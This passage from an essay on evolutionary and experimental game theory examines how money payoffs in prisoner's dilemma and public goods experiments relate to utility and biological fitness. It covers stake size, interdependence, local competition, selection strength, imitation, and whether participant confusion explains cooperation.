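Both rows show slightly more cooperation with payoffs in cents, as Furlong and Opfer would expect. Neither difference is significant, but each cell had only about 25 people, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. The first study is better evidence about ordinary experiments because its participants had human partners, real pay and time to learn.

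The paid participants cooperated significantly more than the unpaid ones. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating earns more over many rounds, so real money may have led people to think harder about the long run. But Kagel and Schley recruited the paid group through the economics department and the unpaid group through the psychology department, so some of the gap may come from who took part. They add that Furlong and Opfer's unpublished results from psychology students showed the same gap. Messé similarly found in 1971 that people who had signed up for money cooperated more than those who had signed up for research credit, though the size of the reward made no significant difference.

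Whether experimenters pay at all seems to matter more than how much they pay. *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games* (2018) describes a review in which Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth compared 74 studies. In most of them, higher pay did not change average performance, and any effect it had was usually to make the results less variable. Camerer and Hogarth concluded that paying something instead of nothing can increase effort, but that raising a modest payment usually changes nothing. More recent comparisons of paid and hypothetical individual decisions have mostly found no significant difference.

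Most of this evidence comes from people deciding alone, but *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games* reports a test with games. In it, 94 people in Leicester made a single choice in each of 12 games, with a top payoff of either £5 or £25. Average earnings from the games were £3.44 in the £5 group and £17.45 in the £25 group, but the groups' choices did not differ significantly in any game. None of these games had a dominant strategy, so none was a prisoner's dilemma. The article also cites a one-shot public goods experiment in which stake size affected neither cooperation nor punishment.

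These results support pooling experiments that paid different amounts. They don't show how people would act if cooperating cost a month's wages, since even the higher payment was only about the price of a meal out.

### Money that participants have earned

Experimenters usually give participants the money they play with, and people might share a windfall more freely than money they had earned. Harrison and El Mouden tested this at the University of Oxford by having some participants work for their money. One task was filling boxes with pipette tips, which most participants found dull, and the other was holding a squat for as long as possible or for a fixed time.

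In a dictator game, 90 people decided how much of a sum between £2 and £10 to give to the charity Oxfam. Those who had worked for the money gave the same share as those who had been given it. People with larger sums gave a slightly smaller share, perhaps because a tenth of £2 seemed too little to keep.

Another 72 people played a public goods game in groups of three. Everyone had £1 in each of five rounds and could pay some of it into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. Some groups had to earn their money for the third round. Working had no significant overall effect on contributions in that round (p = 0.067). But among people who had never heard of game theory, those who had filled boxes contributed less than those who had squatted. This difference disappeared by the last two rounds.

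The subgroup result is weak, because only 33 of the 72 participants had never heard of game theory, and they were spread over three conditions. Working for the money also didn't make everyone feel that they owned it. Of the 60 people who worked for their money in the dictator game, only 36 agreed that they had earned it, and only 24 felt that it belonged to them. Other evidence is mixed, but Harrison and El Mouden cite a meta-analysis in which people gave less on average in dictator games after earning their money. They also cite a reanalysis of a public goods experiment in which more people contributed nothing when they played with their own money. Experiments with free money may therefore overstate generosity somewhat.

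### When the partner's earnings matter too

A deeper objection is that participants may care about more than their own earnings, however carefully the experimenter sets them. Let α be the value a player places on a euro in the partner's pocket, compared with a euro of her own. In a donation game, her utility from mutual cooperation is then (1 + α)(b − c), from defecting on a cooperator b − αc, from cooperating alone αb − c, and from mutual defection 0. Putting these into the grim-trigger formula gives a threshold of

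δ ≥ (c − αb) / (b − αc)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold depends heavily on α:

| Value of the partner's euro (α) | Best choice in a single round | Lowest δ for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (she dislikes the partner's gains) | defect | 0.50 |
| 0 | defect | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | defect | 0.14 |
| above 1/3 | cooperate | none needed |

An experimenter who calculates in euros gets a cooperation threshold of 0.33 for every player. A player who values her partner's euro at only 20 cents is still in a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation is worthwhile for her at less than half that threshold. If she values it at more than a third of a euro, she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

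If participants cooperate where game theory predicts they won't, the theory may not be at fault. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argues that it is usually premature to claim that participants violate Nash equilibrium, because the experiments reject only a combination of assumptions about their preferences, rationality and knowledge. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, adds that every test also relies on side assumptions, such as adequate pay and clear instructions. Any of these assumptions could be the one that failed.

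Experimenters have tried to design studies that rule out concern for others. Duffy and colleagues replaced the partner with a computer, but this also removes the relationship that reciprocity is about. Crawford's notes mention an experiment in which Binmore and colleagues told participants, "You will be doing us a favor if you maximize your money payoffs." This might make people act selfishly, but it also tells them what the experimenters want, which Crawford advises against.

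The objection matters little for many purposes. If researchers assign people to treatments at random, each treatment should contain about the same mix of generous, selfish and envious people. A difference in cooperation between two values of δ, or between two rewards, is then an effect of the treatment, whatever preferences the participants have. The objection mainly affects claims that depend on an exact threshold or on how much people cooperate in a single treatment.

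A hypothesis can be worth testing even if it is not about utility. Woodward (2008), in *Social Preferences in Experimental Economics*, distinguishes testing whether people always maximise their own expected earnings from measuring any other preferences they have. Money payoffs suit the first task well because the hypothesis is about money. The second is harder because the researcher has to find preferences that also explain behaviour in other settings.

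Guala (2005) argues in *Has Game Theory Been Refuted?* that game theory has empirical content and faces real anomalies, though they were discovered only recently. He rejects some defenders' reply that the theory can accommodate any choice if the theorist adjusts the players' preferences. He also rejects the opposite view, that ordinary prisoner's dilemma experiments refuted the theory long ago.

Experimenters can keep the theory testable by measuring preferences in one task and using them to predict choices in another. Suppose someone deciding alone gives up a euro only when the other person gets more than 5. Her α, the weight she gives the other person's money, is then 0.2, so she should defect in a one-shot donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. If she cooperates, that weight can't explain it, and raising her α to fit would contradict her earlier choices. This test assumes that people give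 others' money the same weight in both tasks, and Woodward finds little evidence that preferences are so stable.

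## How money payoffs and fitness effects come apart

Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) defines cooperation as giving up some reproductive potential to help others. Participants in experiments give up euros, which affect reproduction only indirectly. A euro pays for food, rent or free time, which may help its owner survive and raise children. The share of the next generation those children make up also depends on how many children everyone else has.

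Bshary and Raihani argue that payoffs rise and fall with fitness in populations whose members mix freely, but often correspond poorly to it in populations made up of relatives or competing groups. Each step in converting money to fitness can change which game the players are in, even if the sums of money stay the same.

### Units that are not equally useful

A hungry person gains more from a first meal than from a fifth. If fitness grows with the square root of each round's payoff, defecting is still best in a single round, but the grim-trigger threshold falls to 0.41, the same value as when the square roots represented utility. Other resources, like savings towards a house, are useful mainly in large amounts, and squaring the payoffs is a simple way to represent this.

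| | Payoffs unchanged | Square roots | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T, R, P, S** | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2.24, 1.73, 1, 0 | 25, 9, 1, 0 |
| **Lowest δ if the partner plays grim trigger** | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| **Lowest δ if the partner plays tit-for-tat** | 0.67 | 0.41 | none |
| **Lowest δ if the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect** | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Taking the square root of each payoff shrinks the temptation, T − R, from 2 to 0.5, but the loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S, stays at 1. Cooperation becomes easier to sustain with a partner who is sure to reciprocate, but riskier with one who might not. Squaring the payoffs instead violates the condition 2R > T + S, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 12.5 per round, compared with 9 for constant cooperation.

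The square-root figures apply to a player with no other income. If the player gets another 10 units from elsewhere each round, and fitness grows with the square root of the total, the grim-trigger threshold is 0.48. With 100 units from elsewhere, it is almost exactly 0.50. A rich participant and a poor one can therefore face different thresholds when playing for the same payoffs.

Fitness can also change in jumps. Suppose an individual needs a certain amount of food to survive the day and gains nothing from any surplus:

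| Food needed | Gets 5 (T) | Gets 3 (R) | Gets 1 (P) | Gets 0 (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | survives | survives | survives | dies |
| 3 units | survives | survives | dies | dies |
| 5 units | survives | dies | dies | dies |

If a player needs 1 unit to survive, defecting guarantees survival, and cooperating risks death for no benefit. If players need 3 units, a player's choice doesn't affect its own survival but decides whether its partner survives, so even a tiny chance of help in return makes cooperation worthwhile. If they need 5, two cooperators both die.

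In *Wealth-relative effects in cooperation games*, Shuler (2019) simulated neighbours who store food and must keep their stock above a survival threshold. Two neighbours who ignore each other produce 1 unit each. If they farm together they get 1.1 each, but if only one defects, the defector takes all 2.2. The cooperator then gets 1 unit less than it would have produced alone, and needs ten rounds of joint farming to make up the loss. Tit-for-tat did badly near the survival threshold, probably because it always starts by cooperating. Low-risk strategies did better for both rich and poor players.

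Shuler also reanalysed an experiment in which Buchan and colleagues gave people in six countries tokens to keep or share. The tokens had the same purchasing power everywhere. People in more globalised countries shared more, but Shuler suggests that differences in wealth could explain this. Shuler estimates that the $15 at stake would buy a city lunch in the United States but cover about a day's expenses in Iran. The evidence is weak, because there were only six countries and Shuler chose a way of adjusting for wealth that fitted the data.

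A later payoff may also be worth less because a hungry animal can't wait for it. *Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence* (Chia and Dubois, 2017) cites studies in which pigeons and blue jays kept cooperating at high levels only when researchers reduced the pull of immediate food, for example by making the birds complete a series of trials before they could eat. If food in the next round is worth 20 per cent less than food now, a continuation probability of 0.6 has the same effect as one of 0.48, which is below the threshold of 0.5.

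### Partners who depend on each other

Suppose a married couple with a joint bank account play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 euros. Only their total matters to them, and it is 6 euros if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each does best by cooperating, whatever the other does, although defecting would always earn that player more personally.

Fitness can work in the same way. Let an individual's fitness be its own payoff plus s times its partner's, where s measures their interdependence. For the customary payoffs, this gives:

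| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3s | 5s |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + s |

Against a cooperator, defecting is better if 5 > 3 + 3s, which means s < 2/3. Against a defector, defecting is better if 1 + s > 5s, which means s < 1/4. The best choice therefore changes twice as s rises:

| s | Both cooperate (R) | Defect on a cooperator (T) | Cooperate with a defector (S) | Both defect (P) | Best choice |
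|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | defect |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 1 | 1.2 | defect |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | the opposite of the partner's choice |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 5 | 4 | 1.8 | cooperate |

Below 1/4, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1/4 and 2/3, it is a snowdrift game, in which T > R > S > P. The name comes from a story about two drivers stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift, each of whom can dig or stay in the car. In the version in *Evolution of Cooperation*, a clear road benefits both drivers equally, and they split the cost if both dig. If a clear road is worth 4 to each driver and digging costs 2, a driver gets 4 by letting the other dig, 3 by sharing the work, 2 by digging alone and 0 if nobody digs. Each would rather leave the digging to the other, but digging alone is better than staying stuck. If digging cost 5, digging alone would be worse than staying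 stuck, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* gives cooperative hunting as an example of a snowdrift game.

In a single-round snowdrift game, natural selection leads to a mixture of cooperators and defectors, because each type does better when it is rare. With the usual payoffs, the share of cooperators settles at (4s − 1)/(1 + s), which is two thirds when s is 0.5.

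Above 2/3, the game is a prisoner's delight, also known as a harmony game, in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Selection favours cooperation even in a single round, without reciprocity. By biologists' definitions, this is mutual benefit rather than altruism, although it looks like a sacrifice if one counts only the cooperator's own payoff.

In the donation game, cooperating changes the actor's fitness by sb − c whatever the partner does. The game therefore changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to a prisoner's delight as s rises past c/b, and is never a snowdrift game. The condition sb > c looks like Hamilton's rule, which states that selection favours helping relatives when rB > C, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, B is the recipient's fitness gain and C is the helper's fitness loss. But r reflects shared genes, whereas s reflects how much one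 individual's survival and reproduction depend on another's, so s can be high between unrelated mates.

The same algebra describes a player who cares about a partner's earnings, with α in place of s. But α and s can differ, because people may care about strangers whose survival doesn't affect their own, or dislike neighbours they depend on.

Zebra finches show how hard it is to detect interdependence. *What's in a Moment* reports that zebra finches typically pair for life and that males and females share the care of their young about evenly. A finch whose mate goes hungry may therefore lose some of its own chicks. St-Pierre and colleagues had zebra finches play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food. The birds did not cooperate with strangers but cooperated almost unconditionally with their mates. Bshary and Raihani think this may be due to interdependence.

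Chia and Dubois instead propose that finches cooperate only with a partner they expect to meet again. They also point out that the birds in the earlier study had first learned to cooperate in a game where cooperating was the better choice. In their own experiment, four established pairs took turns as donor. The researchers had sorted the birds by self-control, measured by whether a bird walked around a transparent cylinder to reach seeds or bumped into it.

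| | Self-controlled pairs | Impulsive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall cooperation** | 41% | 27% |
| **Cooperation after both had cooperated** | 71% | 37% |
| **Cooperation after both had defected** | 24% | 29% |

A bird with s above 2/3 should cooperate whatever its mate did last. The self-controlled birds responded to their mates' moves, much like players of generous tit-for-tat, and the impulsive birds cooperated about 30 per cent of the time whatever their mates did. Neither pattern suggests strong interdependence, but the experiment could hardly have detected it. The birds had unlimited food outside the sessions, so a few seeds more or less would not have affected their mates' survival, even if mates depend on each other in the wild.

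Weak responses to a mate's last move would not rule out reciprocity either. In *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, Leimar and Bshary (2024) modelled animals that exchange help with friends. They found that a loose, delayed form of reciprocity can be evolutionarily stable if each animal has relatively few social partners.

Evolution can also change the payoffs. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) models predators that hunt in pairs and whose rewards depend on their behaviour and on a physical trait that evolves. In its example, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma into snowdrift games and then into a harmony game, the same order as when s increases. An experimenter who fixes the payoffs at 5, 3, 1 and 0 rules out this kind of change.

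Players in most money experiments are anonymous strangers, so s is close to zero between them, but their habits may come from relationships in which s was high. Bshary and Raihani cite the hypothesis that interdependence was key to the evolution of human cooperation, and ask whether interdependence was much stronger in humans than in other species.

### Partners who compete with each other

Partners may also compete, for example when two neighbours' offspring will need the same piece of land. A gain for one is then partly a loss for the other, so s is negative. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the grim-trigger threshold, which works out as (2 − 3s)/(4 − s), rises:

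| s | T, R, P, S | Lowest δ for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | 5, 2.4, 0.8, −1 | 0.62 |
| −0.5 | 5, 1.5, 0.5, −2.5 | 0.78 |
| −1 | 5, 0, 0, −5 | none |

When s = −1, only the difference between the two players' payoffs matters. Mutual cooperation is then worth no more than mutual defection, so no threat can make cooperation worthwhile.

West, Gardner and colleagues (2006) had people play a prisoner's dilemma for cash prizes in *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans*. Players cooperated less when competition was more local. To see why this can happen, suppose 20 euros go to whichever of two partners scores more, and they split the money if they tie. Two cooperators get 10 euros each, and so do two defectors, so mutual cooperation gains them nothing. But if the prize goes to the best of 100 players, two partners who earn 3 points a round by cooperating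 pull ahead of all the pairs who defect and earn 1.

West, Gardner and colleagues conclude that cooperation is most likely when small numbers of people interact repeatedly but compete for resources with a much larger population. This is a problem for theories that rely on small groups to make reciprocity work, because members of a small group who meet often may also compete with each other for food, land or mates. The experimenters controlled the scale of competition through the prizes, so the experiment doesn't show how local competition for reproduction is in any particular human society.

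*Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports that competition between groups sharply increased contributions within groups in a public goods experiment, even when the groups changed every round. Participants also earned more on average. Under such competition, a contribution that helps other members of the group also helps the contributor beat outsiders, which makes the members interdependent.

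Some of the earliest evidence that people compete with their partners comes from Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and colleagues, who ran money experiments between 1959 and 1962. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) revisits one of their games, H4. Two cooperators got 4 each and two defectors got nothing. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator 1. Cooperating paid more whatever the other player did, but in 72 per cent of plays at least one player defected. This implies that about 47 per cent of choices were defections, if everyone was equally likely to defect and chose independently.

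A player who defects in H4 loses 1 point, and the partner loses 3. That makes sense for someone who feels each point the partner gets as a loss of more than a third of a point. Minas and colleagues concluded that their participants were largely trying to maximise the difference between the two scores. Some may instead have been confused, since early experimenters didn't routinely check that participants understood the payoffs.

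The essay's account of H4 in terms of relative payoffs needs care, because selection in a large population depends on how an individual does compared with the average, not with its partner. A cooperator in H4 always has more offspring than a defector would in its place, so defectors die out. In a very small population, however, the partner is a large part of the average. Suppose everyone plays H4 with everyone else and a single player defects. In a population of three, the defector earns 6 and the cooperators earn 5 each. In a population of four, everyone earns 9, and in a population of five, the defector earns 12 and the others earn 13 each. At least with these payoffs, selection favors lowering one's own payoff to harm a partner only in populations of two or three.

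Most later experimenters used the research budget to pay each participant for their own points, so one participant's earnings didn't reduce another's. This removes competition from the money payoffs but not from participants' habits or feelings.

### How much a payoff counts

A game is usually only one of many influences on fitness. Biologists represent this with a number w, called the strength of selection, and turn an individual's average payoff π into fitness with one of two formulas:

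fitness = 1 − w + wπ

fitness = exp(wπ)

If w is 0, the game has no effect on fitness. Under the first formula, individuals with average payoffs of 3 and 1 have fitnesses of 1.02 and 1 if w is 0.01, and 3 and 1 if w is 1. When payoffs are negative, the first formula can give a negative fitness, so modellers have to keep w small or use the second formula, which always gives a positive fitness.

Neither formula changes the equilibria in a large population. The first multiplies every payoff by w and adds the same amount to each, which leaves the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) unchanged. The second applies to the average payoff from all of an individual's games, so a higher average always gives higher fitness. Applying it to each round separately would change the game, as the square root did.

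In a finite population, w determines how often chance overrules selection. Suppose 100 individuals all play a one-shot donation game with one another, with b = 3 and c = 1. A cooperator always averages d = 1.03 less than a defector. That is the cost of 1 plus a little extra, because a cooperator can't receive its own gift. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to exp(wπ), and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. The chance that a lone cooperator's descendants eventually take over a population of defectors is

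(exp(wd) − 1) / (exp(100wd) − 1)

If mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions, the population nearly always consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors, and the formula also gives the share of time the population spends in each state.

| Strength of selection (w) | Chance that a lone cooperator takes over | Share of time when everyone cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
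| 0.001 | 0.95% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.57% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.0004% | 0.004% |

Defection is the only equilibrium whenever w is above 0, yet the population cooperates almost half the time at w = 0.001 and almost never at w = 0.1. A biologist therefore can't predict how much cooperation will evolve without knowing how much the payoffs affect reproduction, which a payoff table in euros doesn't show. Many mathematical results, such as those of Sun and colleagues on networks, apply only when selection is weak.

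Multiplying all the sums in a money game by the same number wouldn't change its equilibria, but it may change how people play. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied contestants on the game show *Golden Balls*, many of whom played for far more than laboratories pay. Contestants cooperated less when the stakes were larger. The programme wasn't an experiment, so those who reached large stakes may have differed in other ways from those who played for less.

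### Copying instead of reproducing

Many models of human cooperation replace reproduction with imitation, so strategies spread culturally instead of genetically. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* points out that biological evolution doesn't require individuals to have any particular mental abilities, whereas people who imitate success have to know which strategies others use and which of them earn higher payoffs.

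Money is a more natural payoff in a model of copying, because people can see it and compare it. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, measured how people copy one another. They had 400 biology students play 25 rounds in groups of 16. In each round, each student made one choice that applied to all four neighbours on a virtual grid. The possible payoffs per neighbour were 40, 30, 10 and 0 cents. After each round, the students saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. In 15 of the groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 the computer rearranged them every round.

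To describe copying, Traulsen and colleagues used a formula from theoretical models, the Fermi rule. A player compares their earnings with those of the most successful neighbour who made the other choice, and switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much more the neighbour earned and β measures how strongly earnings affect copying, much as w does for reproduction. The best estimate of β was 1.2. With earnings in euros, a player would switch 50 per cent of the time if the neighbour earned the same, 77 per cent if the neighbour earned 1 euro more and 23 per cent if the neighbour earned 1 euro less. Hilbe and colleagues' simulated players, who copied someone earning 1 more with a 73 per cent chance, responded to payoffs about as strongly. Traulsen and colleagues note that their estimate is high enough that results for weak selection may not always apply.

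The fit does not show that defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators. Earnings also explained only part of what people did. In the first rounds, 62 per cent of choices matched those of the most successful player in the neighbourhood, but random choices would also match about half the time. Traulsen and colleagues estimate that only about 24 per cent of early choices were true imitation, rising to about 70 per cent by the last round.

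Even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as a player, cooperators switched to defection 28 per cent of the time and defectors to cooperation 25 per cent of the time, though the first figure comes from only 45 cases. Biologists would call such changes mutations, and many models assume they are far rarer. In models, cooperators on a grid can survive by forming clusters, in which they mostly meet one another. The students' frequent changes broke up any clusters. Whether or not the neighbours stayed the same, cooperation started at about 70 per cent and fell at a similar rate.

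A fitted formula doesn't prove that people copied their neighbours because of what they earned. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) tested this by having 144 people, mostly students, play 50 rounds on the same kind of grid and showing only 80 of them their neighbours' earnings. Cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to about 30 per cent within roughly ten rounds in both conditions, and total earnings did not differ significantly. But players who could see their neighbours' earnings were more likely to switch when the gap in earnings was larger, and somewhat less likely to cooperate overall. Grujić and Lenaerts treated every choice as a separate data point, although players in the same session influence one another, so the difference in cooperation is less certain than their statistics suggest.

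People can also change strategy by trial and error, without copying anybody. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2018) call this process "selection" and measure success "in terms of fitness or payoff" in *Exploiting a cognitive bias promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*. Their 388 students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, some with a third option that cost more than cooperating and was worse for sustaining cooperation. Hardly anyone chose it, but the median cooperation rate was 61 per cent when it was available and 31 per cent when it wasn't. The payoffs for cooperating and defecting were the same in both conditions. The difference came from how people perceived their options, which has no counterpart in a model where genes determine the strategy.

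Cultural and genetic transmission can favour opposite strategies. Suppose half of a population uses a strategy that brings higher earnings but leaves less time for a family, so they have 1.9 children on average while everyone else has 2.1. If children always inherit their parents' strategy, its share falls from 50 to 47.5 per cent in a generation. Now suppose that each year 1 per cent of the other people switch to it because they see that it earns more. After 25 years, copying alone would raise its share from 50 to 61 per cent, which more than offsets the effect of smaller families. A model that treats money as the payoff would then correctly predict what people do but be wrong about which families leave the most descendants.

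## What cooperation in one-shot money games shows

The difference between earning money and leaving descendants matters most when nobody can return a favour. In an example from *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, a traveller tips a waiter in a place she never plans to visit again. The law doesn't require the tip, the waiter isn't a relative, and nobody she knows is there to see it. One-shot anonymous games recreate this situation in the laboratory, and many participants still give money.

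### The finding and the argument built on it

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemmas that Charness and colleagues ran, up to 60 per cent of participants cooperated. *The Resurrection of Group Selection as a Theory of Human Cooperation* (Price, 2008) reports that people usually contribute 40 to 60 per cent of their money in the first rounds of public goods games. They contribute less when the rules prevent any return, but still more than someone trying only to maximise their earnings would.

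People also give up money to punish. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, report that responders in industrialised societies very often reject offers below 20 per cent, and that raising the stakes has little effect on this. In one Indonesian study, the sum was worth three months' income.

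Fehr and Henrich also describe a prisoner's dilemma in which Ann moves first and Ben sees her choice before making his own. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 0. Once Ann has cooperated, Ben gets 7 by defecting or 5 by cooperating. In versions with more than two levels of cooperation, 40 to 60 per cent of people in Ben's position give more the more Ann gives. A similar share give nothing, however much she gives.

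Anthropologists have found generosity outside universities as well. Price reviews a project that ran ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 25 per cent of the stake among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 per cent among the Lamalera of Indonesia, and people did not consistently offer the minimum in any of the societies.

Ernst Fehr, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd, Joseph Henrich and others call this behaviour strong reciprocity. A strong reciprocator gives up resources to reward people who have been kind and to punish people who break a norm of cooperation, even when they gain nothing from it later. Price points out that the name is confusing, because strong reciprocators don't expect anyone to return their help.

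Several of these researchers draw a conclusion about evolution from the experiments. The argument needs five premises:

1. In anonymous one-shot games, many people give up money to help or punish strangers.
2. They understand the payoffs, so they give up the money on purpose.
3. They expect nothing back.
4. Giving up the money lowers their lifetime fitness.
5. In the environments where this tendency evolved, it also lowered the fitness of those who had it, compared with other members of their group.

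If all five premises are true, the behaviour is biologically altruistic, and neither kinship nor reciprocity can explain how it evolved. Selection must have favoured it in some other way, such as through competition between groups. The experiments support the first premise well, but the other four are much less certain.

### Participants who misunderstand the payoffs

In an ordinary public goods game, a selfish player contributes nothing. Nobody can contribute less, so every mistake looks like generosity. In 2010, Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues changed the payoffs so that each player earned the most by contributing everything. Contributions rose, but people still held some money back. Selfish and generous players who understood the game would both have contributed everything, so those who held back either wanted to earn more than the others or were confused.

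Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested for confusion in 616 participants in Lausanne. Each participant had 20 units of money and played in a group of four. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally, so a player got back only 0.4 of each unit contributed. Everyone first made a single decision in a group with three computers that chose at random. The participants knew that no other person would benefit, yet 82 per cent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of the 20 units.

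They then played nine rounds in fixed groups of four people. Contributions usually fall over such a game, and there are two main explanations. Generous people may cut back when others disappoint them, or confused people may learn that contributing loses money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two by varying what participants saw after each round:

| Participants saw | Groups | Average fall per round (percentage points) |
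|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 1.0 |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Their own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 |

Contributions did not fall significantly faster when players saw what others had contributed than when they saw nothing. Showing players their own earnings as well made contributions fall significantly faster, at almost twice the rate, even though anyone who understood the game could have worked out those earnings from the others' contributions.

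After the nine rounds, participants played with the computers once more and contributed 27 to 35 per cent, depending on what they had seen. The experimenters also asked whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should take others' contributions into account. Only 25 per cent correctly said no. When asked about their motives, 54 per cent said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 28 per cent wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

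The groups stayed together for all nine rounds, so these were repeated games, and some players may have contributed early to encourage the others. The first decision with the computers is better evidence. People contributed 41 per cent to computers, and about 47 per cent in their first round with other people. Generosity may account for more than this 6-point difference, because some people may treat computers as they would treat people, out of habit.

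Researchers who believe that people cooperate conditionally explain the decline differently. Fehr and Henrich cite an experiment in which about half the participants were willing to contribute if others did, but most of these contributed somewhat less than the others' average. About 30 per cent contributed nothing. Average contributions therefore fell short of what people expected, so they expected less in the next round and reduced their contributions again.

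The evidence for conditional cooperation comes largely from the strategy method, in which participants state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, warn that someone who misunderstands the payoffs can look like a conditional cooperator. Burton-Chellew and others found in 2016 that people contributed conditionally in the same way when playing with computers.

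Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tried to remove confusion by telling about half of their 93 students that contributing nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did, and explaining why. These students still contributed an average of 7.5 of their 20 points over ten rounds, compared with 9.1 among the rest. Under the strategy method, 67 per cent of them were classed as conditional cooperators, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Neither difference was significant, but the experiment could reliably have detected only a gap of about 3.4 points or more in average contributions, so it can't exclude a modest effect of confusion. People who have read how to maximise their earnings may still give away more than a third of their money.

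Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training and found that they contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers. Participants had to pass a quiz before they could play, and at most 4 per cent then failed a question about how much to contribute if the other members had put in 30 units. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, question whether the training worked. They point out that in one of the two experiments, 74 per cent still failed a question about whether the best contribution depends on what others contribute. Some participants may have thought that their choice could influence the others within the same round.

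Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, and that participants in that study still contributed a lot to computers. Wang and colleagues maintain in their *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024) that confusion should not be used to explain cooperation in these games.

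Asking people whether they understand a task doesn't establish whether they do. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 per cent of participants reported that they had not fully understood the task, a far smaller share than fail test questions in other experiments.

Confusion therefore probably accounts for a large part of the contributions in public goods games, so the size of a contribution is a poor measure of generosity. Trained players give more to people than to computers, and that difference is better evidence of concern for others. Confusion is an unlikely explanation in the simplest games. A dictator only has to understand that she loses the money she gives away, and a responder who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game knows she will get nothing.

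### What people expect back, and what the gift costs them

Participants may suspect that somebody will identify them, or that they will meet their partners again. After a series of anonymous one-shot public goods games, Fehr and Henrich asked 120 people whether they had believed the instructions. Ninety-six per cent said they had assumed they would meet new people in every round and stay anonymous.

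This is good evidence that most participants accept the rules. But the question was yes-or-no, so somebody who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of being recognised could honestly have answered yes. Whether such a small doubt could matter depends on how much a future relationship would be worth.

Even a participant with no doubts about the game may lose only money by cooperating, since a few euros very probably don't affect fitness. Three months' income is more likely to affect it, but researchers who run an ultimatum game for that much still record only who took the money. The experiments don't measure whether the recipient gains fitness either.

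The evolution of a tendency depends more on its average effect than on the loss from any single act. If people who are friendly to strangers lose a little in most encounters and gain a lot in a few, natural selection can favour friendliness. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) compares six explanations of one-shot cooperation. Under five of them, helping in an anonymous one-shot laboratory game is not adaptive. The exception is competition between groups, for which the paper's answer is "maybe". Most of these explanations therefore predict a loss in the laboratory.

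### Habits from repeated and observed dealings

According to the mismatch hypothesis, human psychology evolved in small groups whose members met often and heard about one another's conduct. People who refused to help could lose future help, so generosity usually benefited the giver. People today have the same psychology, so they are generous even in anonymous experiments, where giving brings them no later benefit. Raihani and Bshary compare this with two other tendencies that suited earlier environments, fearing snakes more than cars and craving sugar, fat and salt.

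Hagen and Hammerstein (2006), in *Game theory and human evolution*, review the rival explanation that competition between cultural groups produced these social norms. They conclude that the experiments reveal limits in the simple models of the mind that economists and evolutionary biologists assume. On this view, an unexpected choice in a game may reflect how people process a strange situation more than a preference for sacrifice.

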